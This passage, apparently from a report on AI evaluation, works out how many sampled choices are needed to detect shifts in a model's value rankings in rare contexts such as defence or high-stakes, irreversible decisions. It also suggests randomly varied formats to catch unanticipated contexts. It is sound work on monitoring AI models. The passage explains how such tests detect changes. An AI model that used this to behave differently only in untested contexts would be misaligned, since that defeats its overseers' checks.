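The simplest sampling plan draws from each context in proportion to actual use, but it gives the least data on rare contexts. If 1% of a model's work concerned defence, a sample of 14,175 choices would contain about 142 from defence, or 28 comparisons per value. Only changes of about 56 points or more would be detectable there, compared with 15 when all fields are equally represented.

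A developer could instead decide how large a change it would tolerate in each context and collect enough choices to detect a change of that size. Detecting a 5-point change in defence takes about 18,000 choices. Keeping the other six fields at their present size adds 12,150, bringing the total to about 30,000 per version. That is roughly twice the size of PRISM, but about a quarter of the 125,000 needed to detect a 5-point change in all seven fields.

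Kaplan suggests raising the power, which lowers the risk of missing a change, when overlooking an unsafe model would be worse than a false alarm. At 95% power, PRISM's threshold rises from 15 points to about 18, so keeping it at 15 takes about 40% more data.

Developers can define contexts by their stakes. In the companion study to PRISM, Lee graded dilemmas by five levels of impact and three levels of reversibility. A developer could rank values separately for decisions that affect many people and can't be undone, whatever their subject. This would combine data from decisions about hospital evacuations and military strikes, which might each be too rare to rank separately, but it would hide any change in ranking that occurred in only one of them.

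Developers who judge stakes in advance can miss contexts that matter. Few people, for example, would have called Dubiński and colleagues' Python template high-stakes. A sensible precaution is to reserve part of each test for randomly varied formats, personas and settings. A small random sample probably won't measure a change in any one of them precisely, but it may help the developer find a context that nobody thought to include.
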